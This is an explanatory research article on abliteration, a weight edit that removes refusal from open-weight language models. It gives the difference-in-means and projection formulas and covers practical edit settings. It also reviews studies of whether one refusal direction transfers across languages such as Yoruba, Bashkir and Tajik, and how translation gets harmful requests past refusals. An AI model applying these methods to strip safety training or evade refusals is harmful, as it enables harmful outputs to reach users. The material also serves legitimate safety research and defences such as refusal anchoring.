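# Refusal-removing weight edits across languages, images and extended reasoning

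## Refusal directions and the edits that remove them

Abliteration removes refusal from a language model by editing its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds to text. It applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests. Earlier attacks undid that training by training the model further on harmful requests paired with answers, but abliteration requires no further training. With a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor, a person can estimate where refusal shows up in the model's internal activity, change a few weight matrices and save a copy that refuses far less often. Many such copies are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and free tools automate the process.

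The technique grew out of the finding that a chat model's internal activations for requests it refuses and requests it answers differ, on average, along one direction. Researchers established this mostly with English text prompts, on models that answered immediately. Current models also work in many other languages, take images as input and often write out long reasoning before they reply. A developer who publishes such a model would like to know whether one small edit removes refusal in all of these settings or only in the one where the direction was found.

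### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector starts out as an embedding, which the model looks up in a table according to the token alone. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (a small neural network that works on each token separately). Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that for one token at layer *l*

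x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the attention block and m(l) the output of the MLP block. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

Because the blocks only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. In the standard design, each block ends by multiplying by a matrix, so everything that enters the stream comes from the embedding table or from one of two output matrices per layer. A permanent edit is possible because there are so few matrices to change.

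### How the direction was found

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request and has not begun its answer. They averaged the vectors for the harmful instructions, averaged the vectors for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

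r = mean(x over harmful prompts) − mean(x over harmless prompts).

This is the difference in means. Averaging cancels out details specific to individual prompts and leaves the consistent differences between the two sets. Dividing r by its length gives a vector of length one, which keeps only the direction of r.

The calculation yields one candidate direction for every layer and token position considered. A candidate may not isolate harm, because the two sets of prompts can also differ in topic, tone or length, and the subtraction picks up all of these differences. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed each candidate from the running model on held-out prompts and looked for one whose removal greatly reduced refusal with little effect on harmless prompts. The chosen direction had thus passed a causal test of sorts before the main experiments.

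In those experiments, removing r at every layer and every token made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused, and adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Both effects appeared in all 13 open chat models tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters (individual weights). In Meta's Llama 3 8B, removing r reduced the share of responses to harmful requests that contained a stock refusal phrase from 0.95 to 0.01.

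These results date from June 2024, the models' developers have long since replaced them, and counting stock phrases is a crude measure of refusal. But the two tests together are still stronger evidence than removal alone. Removal could have stopped refusals by damaging the model in general, but such damage doesn't easily explain why adding the same vector makes the model refuse requests for recipes or travel tips.

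The title's claim that one direction *mediates* refusal means that controlling that direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. Other directions may still take part, though readers sometimes take the title to rule this out. Researchers dispute how many directions matter. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, found that different categories of refusal have different directions.

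### What ablation does to a vector

Removing a direction is a projection. For a vector r of length one, directional ablation replaces x with

x' = x − r(r·x).

The dot product r·x (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r, which the formula subtracts from x.

Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and x = (2, 1). Then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, the part of x along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and

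x' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

As a check, r·x' = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Nothing remains along r, so ablating a second time would change nothing.

In this example the operation removes one dimension of two. In a real model it removes one of several thousand, which largely explains why the model still works. The edit may still remove something useful, because a difference in means also includes part of what harmless prompts have in common. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four abliteration tools and found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, changed by anything from a gain of 1.51 percentage points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the tool and the model.

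### From a running model to saved weights

Ablation as just described needs someone to intervene while the model computes. Weight orthogonalization builds the same operation into the weights. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit substitutes

W' = W − r(rᵀW),

where rᵀW is the row of numbers obtained by taking the dot product of r with each column of W. The columns of W are themselves vectors in the residual stream, and the formula ablates r from each of them. Whatever input u the matrix then receives, its output is a combination of those columns, and so it has no component along r:

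r·(W'u) = r·(Wu) − (r·r)(r·(Wu)) = 0, because r·r = 1.

To show that this edit gives exactly the same model as ablation at every layer and token, we can compare two copies. Copy A keeps the original weights, and we ablate r from the stream after the embedding and after every block. In copy B, we replace every writing matrix with its W' and leave the stream alone.

The two streams are identical at the start because copy A projects r out of the original embedding, while copy B looks up an embedding from which the edit has already projected r out.

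Suppose the streams agree at every token just before some block. The edit does not change the matrices that read from the stream, so the block computes the same internal values u in both copies. Copy A adds Wu to the stream x and then ablates. Since x has no component along r, the ablation affects only Wu, and the result is x + Wu − r(r·(Wu)). Copy B adds W'u, which gives the same result. The streams therefore agree after this block and, by induction, after the last one, so the two copies give identical probabilities for every next token.

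The argument holds only if the ablation covers every token, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, including the component along r from any position that wasn't ablated. The edit must also cover everything that writes to the residual stream, including any bias that a block adds after its matrix multiplication.

### Where practical edits fall short

Many edits in use do not meet these conditions. Some deliberately leave out part of the model. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested edits that change the two output matrices of a layer but not the embedding table. The unedited table probably contributes little along r, since each embedding depends on a single token and not on the rest of the request. A more serious problem is that many edits subtract only part of the refusal direction. Tools usually scale the subtracted term by a multiplier,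 which a search sets for each layer to balance removing refusals against disturbing the model's behavior on harmless prompts. At a multiplier of one half, half of what a matrix writes along r remains.

Skipping layers weakens a weight edit more than one might expect from its equivalence to ablation. Ablating the residual stream at one layer erases everything the earlier layers wrote along r. Editing that layer's matrices only stops that layer from writing along r, so what the earlier layers wrote remains in the stream. The two interventions match when they cover the whole model but can differ widely when they do not.

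The argument fails for some models because of their architecture. The blocks of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, and of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise their output before adding it to the stream. They divide the vector by its typical size and then multiply each entry by a learned gain. If the gains are unequal, this changes the vector's direction. Suppose that an edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8), and that the gains are 1 and 2. Ignoring the division, which only rescales the vector, the block adds (0.8, −1.2) to the stream. The dot product with r is now 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48, so the normalisation has put back some of the direction that the edit removed.

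How much this matters varies by model. Young ran a version of the edit that corrects for the gains on four such models, and refusals fell further on all of them, by 3.1 percentage points on OLMo-2-32B and by 19.9 on Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-4-31B also lost 21.4 points of average score on capability tests. Normalisation does not account for all the refusal that survives an edit. With a plain difference-in-means edit, the share of 972 harmful prompts refused fell from 88.3% to 73.8% on Gemma-2-27B, but from 83.2% to 33.5% on OLMo-2-32B, which also normalises its outputs. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which does not, it fell from 76.8% to 47.4%. All three edits left the embeddings unchanged and were limited in how much they could disturb the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, so none is the full projection that the proof describes.

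In the common design for vision-language models, a separate module converts an image into vectors and places them directly in the residual stream, alongside the word embeddings. An edit confined to the language model's own matrices does not change those vectors, so it leaves in place any component they have along the refusal direction r.

### Three kinds of evidence

Experiments on refusal directions intervene in one of three ways, and writers often cite them as if they were interchangeable.

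The most direct evidence about weight edits comes from changing the matrices, saving the model and testing it with no further intervention. Arditi and colleagues did this as well as ablating at run time. They tested the edited models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and on general capability benchmarks, and found that the models kept most of their other behaviour. A successful test shows that the edit removes refusal for the model and prompts tested. A failed test is less conclusive, because the edit may have been weak or incomplete even if one direction does control refusal.

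Ablation while the model runs is the next best evidence. If it covers every layer and token, the equivalence lets us use it to predict what a full weight edit would do. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of ablation in its multilingual experiments. Such results can support a claim about a weight edit if the model's blocks write straight into the stream and the edit is complete. The inference is less safe for models that normalise their blocks' outputs, such as Gemma 2, one of the families tested in the paper. In Gemma 2, run-time ablation removes the direction after normalisation, where an ordinary weight edit cannot reach.

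Steering by addition is weaker evidence that a weight edit will work. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the stream, x' = x + αr, where α sets the amount. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the direction is sufficient to produce refusal. This does not show that the direction is necessary for refusal, and a weight edit works only if it is.

Steering with a negative α is also meant to suppress refusal, but it moves every vector by the same amount, while ablation removes only each vector's component along r. With the numbers used above, subtracting 2r from (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as ablation. But subtracting 2r from a vector that is already (0.8, −0.6) gives (−0.4, −2.2), which lies 2 units along r on the opposite side. Ablation would have left that vector unchanged. Steering can therefore suppress refusal by pushing activations to values that no orthogonalized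 model would produce, and it can also garble answers that an orthogonalized model would give normally.

Saved edits can support a claim about weight edits, and so can complete run-time ablation if the model's architecture allows the result to be applied to saved edits. Adding a direction can show that it is related to refusal in a new setting, but researchers still have to remove it to learn what removal does. This difference matters for work on languages, images and reasoning, where researchers often intervene on a running model and never save an edited one.

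Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models have one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, but only steering along the harmfulness direction also makes them say, when asked, that such a request could cause harm. An edit that removes the refusal direction may therefore leave a model that still represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway.

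### How far one edit reaches

The 2024 result leaves three questions open, and each has rival answers with experiments behind them.

The simplest view is that a model represents refusal the same way in every language. A direction estimated from prompts in English, or in any other safety-aligned language (one in which the unedited model reliably refuses harmful requests), would then remove refusal in every language. The competing view is that transfer depends on safety training. In a language where that training had little effect, the unedited model rarely refuses, prompts in that language may give a poor estimate of the direction, and a rise in compliance after the edit is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

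Developers usually build vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to a language model that has already learned to refuse. This suggests that refusals of image prompts pass through the same few components as refusals of text, and that an edit derived from text would remove both. But when harm is visible only in the image, the model may process it through different components, and a text-derived edit could miss some of the refusals that images trigger. The unedited model may also have seldom refused such images, leaving little for any edit to remove.

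Reasoning models may decide whether to refuse later than other models do. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, assuming that a model has largely decided by then. If a reasoning model has too, and its chain of thought mostly follows from that early state, the same kind of weight edit should work about as well as it does on other models. The other view is that the model decides in its chain of thought, after writing out considerations for and against refusing. The edit would still be in effect at that point, since it acts on every token, including the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a refusal reached through written reasoning still depends on the direction that the edit removes.

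## The case for one refusal direction shared by all languages

The claim that languages share a refusal direction has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that a direction estimated from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. This could be true simply because English dominates the training data, and earlier research suggests that models often use internal representations close to English when processing other languages. The strong version is that English isn't special, so a direction estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts should work about as well as the English one, both in English and in the other languages. Wang and colleagues tested both versions, and later researchers have built on their dataset.

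### The PolyRefuse dataset

Comparing languages requires prompts that mean the same thing in each one. To create PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues took Arditi and colleagues' English prompts and used Google Translate to put them into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. The harmful prompts came from three public safety collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions for training chat models. Including English, PolyRefuse covers 14 languages in seven writing systems.

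For each language, the researchers computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used a smaller validation set to choose among them. To measure refusal quickly across many languages, they checked how likely the model was to begin its answer with a word typical of refusals in that language, such as "Ich" in German. Before computing the directions, they removed the harmful prompts that the model was likely to answer by this measure. This filtering should give a cleaner estimate in languages where the model complies with some harmful requests.

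They tested the models on 572 harmful prompts per language. They translated the answers back into English and gave them to WildGuard, an open moderation model that labels a response as refusing or complying.

The obvious weakness of this evidence is that the test prompts were machine-translated. Wang and colleagues translated the harmful prompts back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals, on a scale where 100 means identical. Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. Some Yoruba prompts had probably lost part of their meaning, so a model that answered one was not necessarily answering a harmful request.

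### Removing the direction, and adding it

Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the harmful prompts in English and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba. Rates in the other languages were much closer to those in English. Gemma's was at most 7.9% in any of them, but Llama's reached 29.2% in Korean.

Wang and colleagues then ablated the English direction at every layer and token. Compliance rose substantially in every language on every model they tried, including a larger Qwen model and models from the Yi family. Even in Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%, so its refusals fell from 43% of responses to 13%. Most of Gemma's refusals in Yoruba therefore depended on a direction estimated entirely from English.

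A stronger test used refusal directions estimated from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Ablating any one of these directions nearly eliminated refusal in all the other safety-aligned languages, with compliance near or above 90% on all three models. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely. Thai is perhaps the most persuasive case, because its direction removed refusal in English even though the two languages are unrelated and use different scripts. Qwen's refusal in Thai was also inconsistent before any edit, when it complied with 21% of the harmful Thai prompts. A direction estimated from Yoruba transferred poorly, which is why the paper's title limits the claim to safety-aligned languages.

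Ablating the English direction cut Llama's refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.02, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. This suggests that the intervention did not simply break the model. Wang and colleagues also ablated two difference-in-means vectors taken from other places in the network. These ablations reduced accuracy slightly more but left refusal at 1.0 and 0.55, so removing an arbitrary difference between harmful and harmless prompts does not have the same effect. The capability tests were in English, though, so they would not have detected damage to the model's Thai or Korean.

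The compliance figures also include some harmless answers, because WildGuard's compliance label does not separate them from harmful ones. In one Korean example, the ablated Gemma model stopped refusing but turned the request into something benign. Wang and colleagues describe such cases as a relatively small fraction.

In the reverse test, adding refusal directions from English, German and Thai reduced compliance with harmful prompts to nearly zero in most languages. On Gemma, the English direction lowered compliance to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. This is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it looks, because a model that refused every prompt, harmful or not, would also score 0%.

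### How parallel the directions need to be

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by the refusal directions of different languages being nearly parallel. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, the cosine equals their dot product.

Let *u* be the English direction and *v* the German one, both of length one, with cosine c = u·v. Ablating *u* from *v* leaves v − cu. The part of this that still lies along *v* is

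v·(v − cu) = 1 − c².

The English edit leaves 19% of the German component in place at a cosine of 0.9 and 75% at a cosine of 0.5. It removes half only when the cosine reaches about 0.71. If refusal in German depended on the component along *v*, a cosine of 0.5 would leave most of the signal in place, and compliance above 90% would be hard to explain. On this reading, the ablation results imply cosines of roughly 0.9 or more.

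Lower cosines might still be enough, because a measured direction is an estimate that includes features of its language unrelated to refusal. Suppose the model uses a single direction *s* in every language, and each language's estimate has cosine *a* with *s*, with the rest of the estimate at right angles to *s* and to the unrelated features in the other languages' estimates. Any two estimates then have cosine c = a² with each other, and ablating either one leaves 1 − a² of *s*, or 1 − c. A measured cosine of 0.5 would therefore leave 50% of the refusal signal instead of 75%, and a cosine of 0.9 would leave 10% instead of 19%.

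The ablation also acts at every layer, while the formula describes the effect of one projection on one vector. Later layers' outputs depend partly on those of earlier layers, so weakening the signal early may stop the model from producing the rest of it.

We cannot tell from the measured cosines how much of this slack the explanation needs. Wang and colleagues show them as heatmaps without printing the values, and describe the similarity as consistently high around the layer each direction was taken from. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) gives one cosine, about −0.01 between the Bashkir and English directions on Qwen2.5-14B, but the model hardly refuses at all in Bashkir. Ablating one of two directions that are this close to orthogonal should leave practically all of the other.

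Even a high cosine would be ambiguous evidence, because every language in PolyRefuse has translations of the same prompts. If the harmful set has more prompts about weapons and the harmless set has more about cooking, that difference appears in every language and raises the cosine between their directions. The causal tests are better evidence. Cosine is symmetric, so if parallel directions explain why the English direction transfers to Thai, the Thai direction should also transfer to English, and it does.

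### Why harmful requests in other languages still get through

Translating a request often defeats refusal, even on recent systems, which is puzzling if one direction controls refusal in every language. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in 78 low-resource languages and looked only at requests that the models had handled safely in English. Mean bypass rates after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, though poor translations may account for part of the pattern across languages.

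Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal direction is the same across languages, but that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less clearly along it in languages other than English. The two kinds of prompt form distinct clusters of activations in English, but the clusters are closer together in other languages, and the harmful prompts that the model answers lie between them.

They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and *b* its average distance to the prompts in the opposite group. The prompt's score is

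(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. It approaches 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and falls to about 0 for clusters that overlap completely. The table sets Wang and colleagues' scores beside the share of harmful prompts with which each unedited model complied.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama: silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma: silhouette |
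|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score on every model. The gap is large on Llama, where a typical English prompt is about twice as far from the opposite group as from its own, and a typical German prompt only about 1.3 times as far. But the scores are poor predictors of which languages are vulnerable. Llama has a higher score in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. Another problem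 may be that the score counts distance in every dimension of the activations, while refusal depends mainly on one if the universality view is right.

Another of their experiments fits the account better. They steered with the difference in means between harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmful prompts that it had refused. Subtracting this difference on answered prompts cut compliance from 100% to 25% or less in all six languages tested. Adding it on refused prompts made the model comply with 20% to 100% of them, depending on the model and language. Harmful requests that succeed and those that fail thus seem to differ in position along an axis, and researchers can move them in either direction along it.

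Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured where prompts lie along the refusal direction. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, adding Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Swahili among others, and tested the same three models. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages pooled together. They call it a harmfulness direction, but it is the same difference in means, and removing it suppresses refusal. They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along that direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was above 85% in most of the languages, including several in which the model usually failed to refuse.

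A model can separate harmful from harmless prompts well and still comply with the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts' scores shift downward in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's score exceeds 5, and that in English harmful prompts score around 8 and harmless ones around 2. If the scores in Khmer are 4 and 0, the model still separates the two groups perfectly but refuses neither. Consistent with this, low-resource languages needed a larger multiple of the refusal direction before refusal peaked.

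This correction fits the universality view better than the original explanation did, because it keeps the shared direction and attributes the failures to how far along that direction prompts fall. However, it does not explain every failure. Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier to decide when to add the direction. Qwen still did not refuse 52.1% of the harmful prompts in Amharic even though the classifier had correctly flagged them and the method had added the direction.

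*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the geometry of safety in English. This held for both literal translations and prompts adapted to local culture, so stiff translation is probably not the whole reason. But the evidence is correlational, so it is less informative about what controls refusal than Aziz and colleagues' interventions.

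### Replications and newer models

Wang and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, as did the two closest replications. Ivanova reran Wang and colleagues' pipeline on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Ablating the English direction brought compliance to at least 97.7% in all three languages, though their compliance rates before ablation were very different.

Aziz and colleagues compared their pooled direction with the English one. Ablating the pooled direction at the most effective layer cut refusal of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages to nearly zero on Qwen and below 15% on Gemma and Llama. It reduced refusal more than ablating the English direction did on Qwen and Gemma, and about as much on Llama. This result would be expected if each language's estimate were a shared direction plus deviations specific to that language, because averaging ten languages cancels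 most of the deviations. But a larger sample of prompts could have a similar effect, so the comparison only suggests a shared direction.

The two groups' judges gave noticeably different refusal rates for Yoruba. GPT-4o-mini, which Aziz and colleagues used, labelled 66.6% of Gemma's responses to harmful Yoruba prompts as refusals, while Wang and colleagues' WildGuard figure implies 43.4%. A gap this large hardly weakens a result in which compliance rises from 2% to 90%, but it makes modest changes in Yoruba difficult to interpret.

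The evidence for newer models is thinner and less direct. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examined LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Steering vectors from Chinese and English prompts made the model less safe at nearly the same layers and token positions. This overlap is notable in such a different kind of model, but it doesn't show that the vectors point in the same direction.

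*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that a Llama model's response can change language and remain a refusal. Steering a Spanish refusal towards English produced a refusal in English. If the model represents language separately from refusal, a separate refusal direction for each language is less necessary.

Behavioural tests indicate how many languages the claim would cover on a newer model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports attack success rates for the unedited Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on the MultiJail set of harmful prompts. The rates were between 9.5% and 14.0% in Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, around 20% in Bengali and Javanese, and 94.9% in Swahili. By the loose standard Wang and colleagues used to count Thai as safety-aligned on Qwen2.5, most of these languages would qualify, but Swahili clearly would not.

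English isn't always the best-protected language either. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and found that 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The analysis also found that a single underlying factor accounts for most of the variation in how models refuse different types of harm. This is compatible with one shared mechanism, but we can't tell from responses alone whether that mechanism is a direction in the activations.

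### Using English directions to strengthen refusal

A shared direction would also help defence, because developers could estimate it in English and use it in languages where safety training is weak. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tried this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method forces the English refusal direction onto the residual stream while the model runs, and it needs no examples from the target language. It restored refusal in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba, and accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 0.35 percentage points.

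*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* also reports that side effects varied widely by model. Few benign prompts were affected on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama 3 8B refused all of them. A narrower version avoided this by steering with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler components. The method failed in Arabic on all four models. This is awkward for the universality view, since Wang and colleagues found that unedited Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 6.1% of harmful Arabic prompts. There may have been little missing refusal to restore, but that does not adequately explain the failure.

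Aziz and colleagues tried to avoid blanket refusal by adding the pooled direction only when their classifier judged a prompt harmful, and ablating it otherwise. After they calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, average refusal in six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Without the target-language examples, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma, but it made Llama worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, since the threshold for using the direction did not carry over even though the direction itself did.

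That distinction may also explain why safety training in English is not enough. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that such training does not transfer reliably even to other European languages. After training, a model can have a usable refusal direction but still not move harmful prompts in some languages far enough along it.

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a term to the training objective that rewards a model for making its representations of different languages more nearly parallel, so that safety training in one language spreads to the rest. If parallel directions also carry an edit from one language to another, this defence makes open-weight models more vulnerable to such edits. The closer the cosines come to 1, the less refusal any language would retain after someone ablates a direction estimated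 in English.

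## The case that transfer depends on a language's safety training

The Yoruba direction's failure to transfer could be specific to Yoruba, or it could happen in any language where a model rarely refuses. Wang and colleagues could not tell which, because Yoruba was the only language in which their models usually complied with harmful requests. Ivanova's replication adds three more languages with little training data.

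### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic. On a scale of language-technology resources from 0 to 5, Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, Yoruba is in class 2, and Belarusian and Thai are in class 3.

Before any edit, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Ivanova tested, complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova then extracted a direction from each of four languages and ablated each one in turn while the model answered harmful prompts in all four. The table gives the resulting compliance rates.

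| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions transfer broadly. The unedited model complied with a quarter of the harmful Belarusian prompts, yet ablating the Belarusian direction still removed nearly all refusal in English. A language therefore doesn't need thorough safety training to yield a usable direction. However, ablating the Bashkir direction barely changed refusal in English.

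The right-hand half of the table is easy to misread. In Bashkir, compliance fell from 87.9% to 72.2% after the edit, though the second figure alone could suggest that the edit was fairly successful.

### Correcting for high starting compliance

Compliance cannot exceed 100%, so no edit could have raised it by more than 8 percentage points in Tajik, while an edit in English had 95 points of room. To compare languages in spite of this ceiling, Ivanova divides the change by the largest increase possible:

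Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before).

The denominator is the share of prompts that the model refused before the edit. Δ is therefore the net share of refusals that the edit removed. It is 1 if every refusal disappears, 0 if the refusal rate stays the same, and negative if the model refuses more often than before.

For Belarusian prompts under the English direction,

Δ = (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753 ≈ 1.00,

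so the edit removed practically all refusals. For Bashkir prompts under the Bashkir direction,

Δ = (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.30.

Refusals rose from 12.1% of responses to 27.8%, or 2.3 times as many.

The same formula applies to the earlier Yoruba result on Gemma 2, where ablating the English direction raised compliance from 0.57 to 0.87. That gives 0.30 / 0.43, or about 0.70, so ablation removed about 70% of refusals even though compliance rose by only 30 points, compared with 75 in Belarusian. In Bashkir, ablating the English direction raised compliance by only 9.8 points but removed 81% of refusals.

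| Direction ablated | Δ in English | Δ in Belarusian | Δ in Bashkir | Δ in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages, those in which the model rarely refuses, do not reliably modulate refusal on any target. This is about right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. These figures are fairly dependable because the unedited model refuses often in both Belarusian and English. The Tajik direction is weak, but it is clearly related to refusal.

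The figures for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are much less certain, because the formula divides by the unedited model's refusal rate, which is low in both languages. That model refused roughly 69 of 572 test prompts in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik. A change of one percentage point in compliance, or about six prompts, moves Δ by 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik, but by only 0.013 in Belarusian. For example, the Belarusian direction has an effect of 0.13 on Bashkir, but the 95% confidence interval for compliance in that test runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, which corresponds to a Δ between −0.08 and 0.35, even if we treat the starting rate as exact.

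The scale is also lopsided when the starting compliance rate is near 1. In Tajik, Δ cannot rise above 1 but can fall as low as −11.5, so the −0.91 in the table reflects a drop in compliance of only about 7 points. The English direction's largest effects remain strong despite these problems. Even at the lower ends of the confidence intervals, it removed about 71% of refusals in Bashkir and 79% in Tajik.

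### Why the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail

The model seems to have a refusal mechanism in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful prompts seldom activate it. The English results count against the alternative explanation that the model has no such mechanism in these languages for a direction to capture. Most of the few refusals in both languages disappeared when Ivanova ablated the English direction, so they depended on the same mechanism as refusals in English. Adding the English direction also lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

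The languages may lack a refusal mechanism of their *own*. Wang and colleagues' list of words that typically open a refusal offers a small hint of this. For Llama in Yoruba the word is "I", which suggests that the model was refusing Yoruba prompts in English.

The other explanation is that the estimates are noisy because the model refuses too few prompts. The PolyRefuse procedure needs 128 harmful prompts that pass its filter for likely refusal. Aziz and colleagues put the pool at 260 harmful training prompts per language. If the model refused these at the same rate as the test prompts, about 196 would pass the filter in Belarusian, 31 in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. Ivanova does not report the actual numbers, which could differ because the filter is based on the probable first word of the answer, while the test rates come from WildGuard's labels. Still, Bashkir and Tajik probably each had fewer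 than 128 refused prompts to sample.

Yoruba fits this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the Yoruba direction transferred better on Gemma than on Qwen or Llama. Gemma also refused the most Yoruba prompts, about 113 by the same arithmetic, compared with 68 for Qwen and 44 for Llama. The language and prompts were the same for all three, so the better transfer on Gemma must come from the model.

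Aziz and colleagues provide some further support. They estimated directions from small numbers of examples in each low-resource language and used them to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. These directions improved with more examples, but with few examples they usually did worse than the direction pooled from high-resource languages, with its threshold adjusted on the same examples.

Sample size probably isn't the whole problem, though. If 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts give an estimate with a cosine of 0.95 to the true direction, and each prompt contributes independent error of similar size, then cutting the harmful prompts to 21 multiplies the squared error by about 3.5 and lowers the cosine to about 0.85. That would still be a good estimate, far above the cosine of −0.01 between the Bashkir and English directions. Tajik also counts against this explanation, because it probably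 had fewer refused prompts than Bashkir but produced the better direction.

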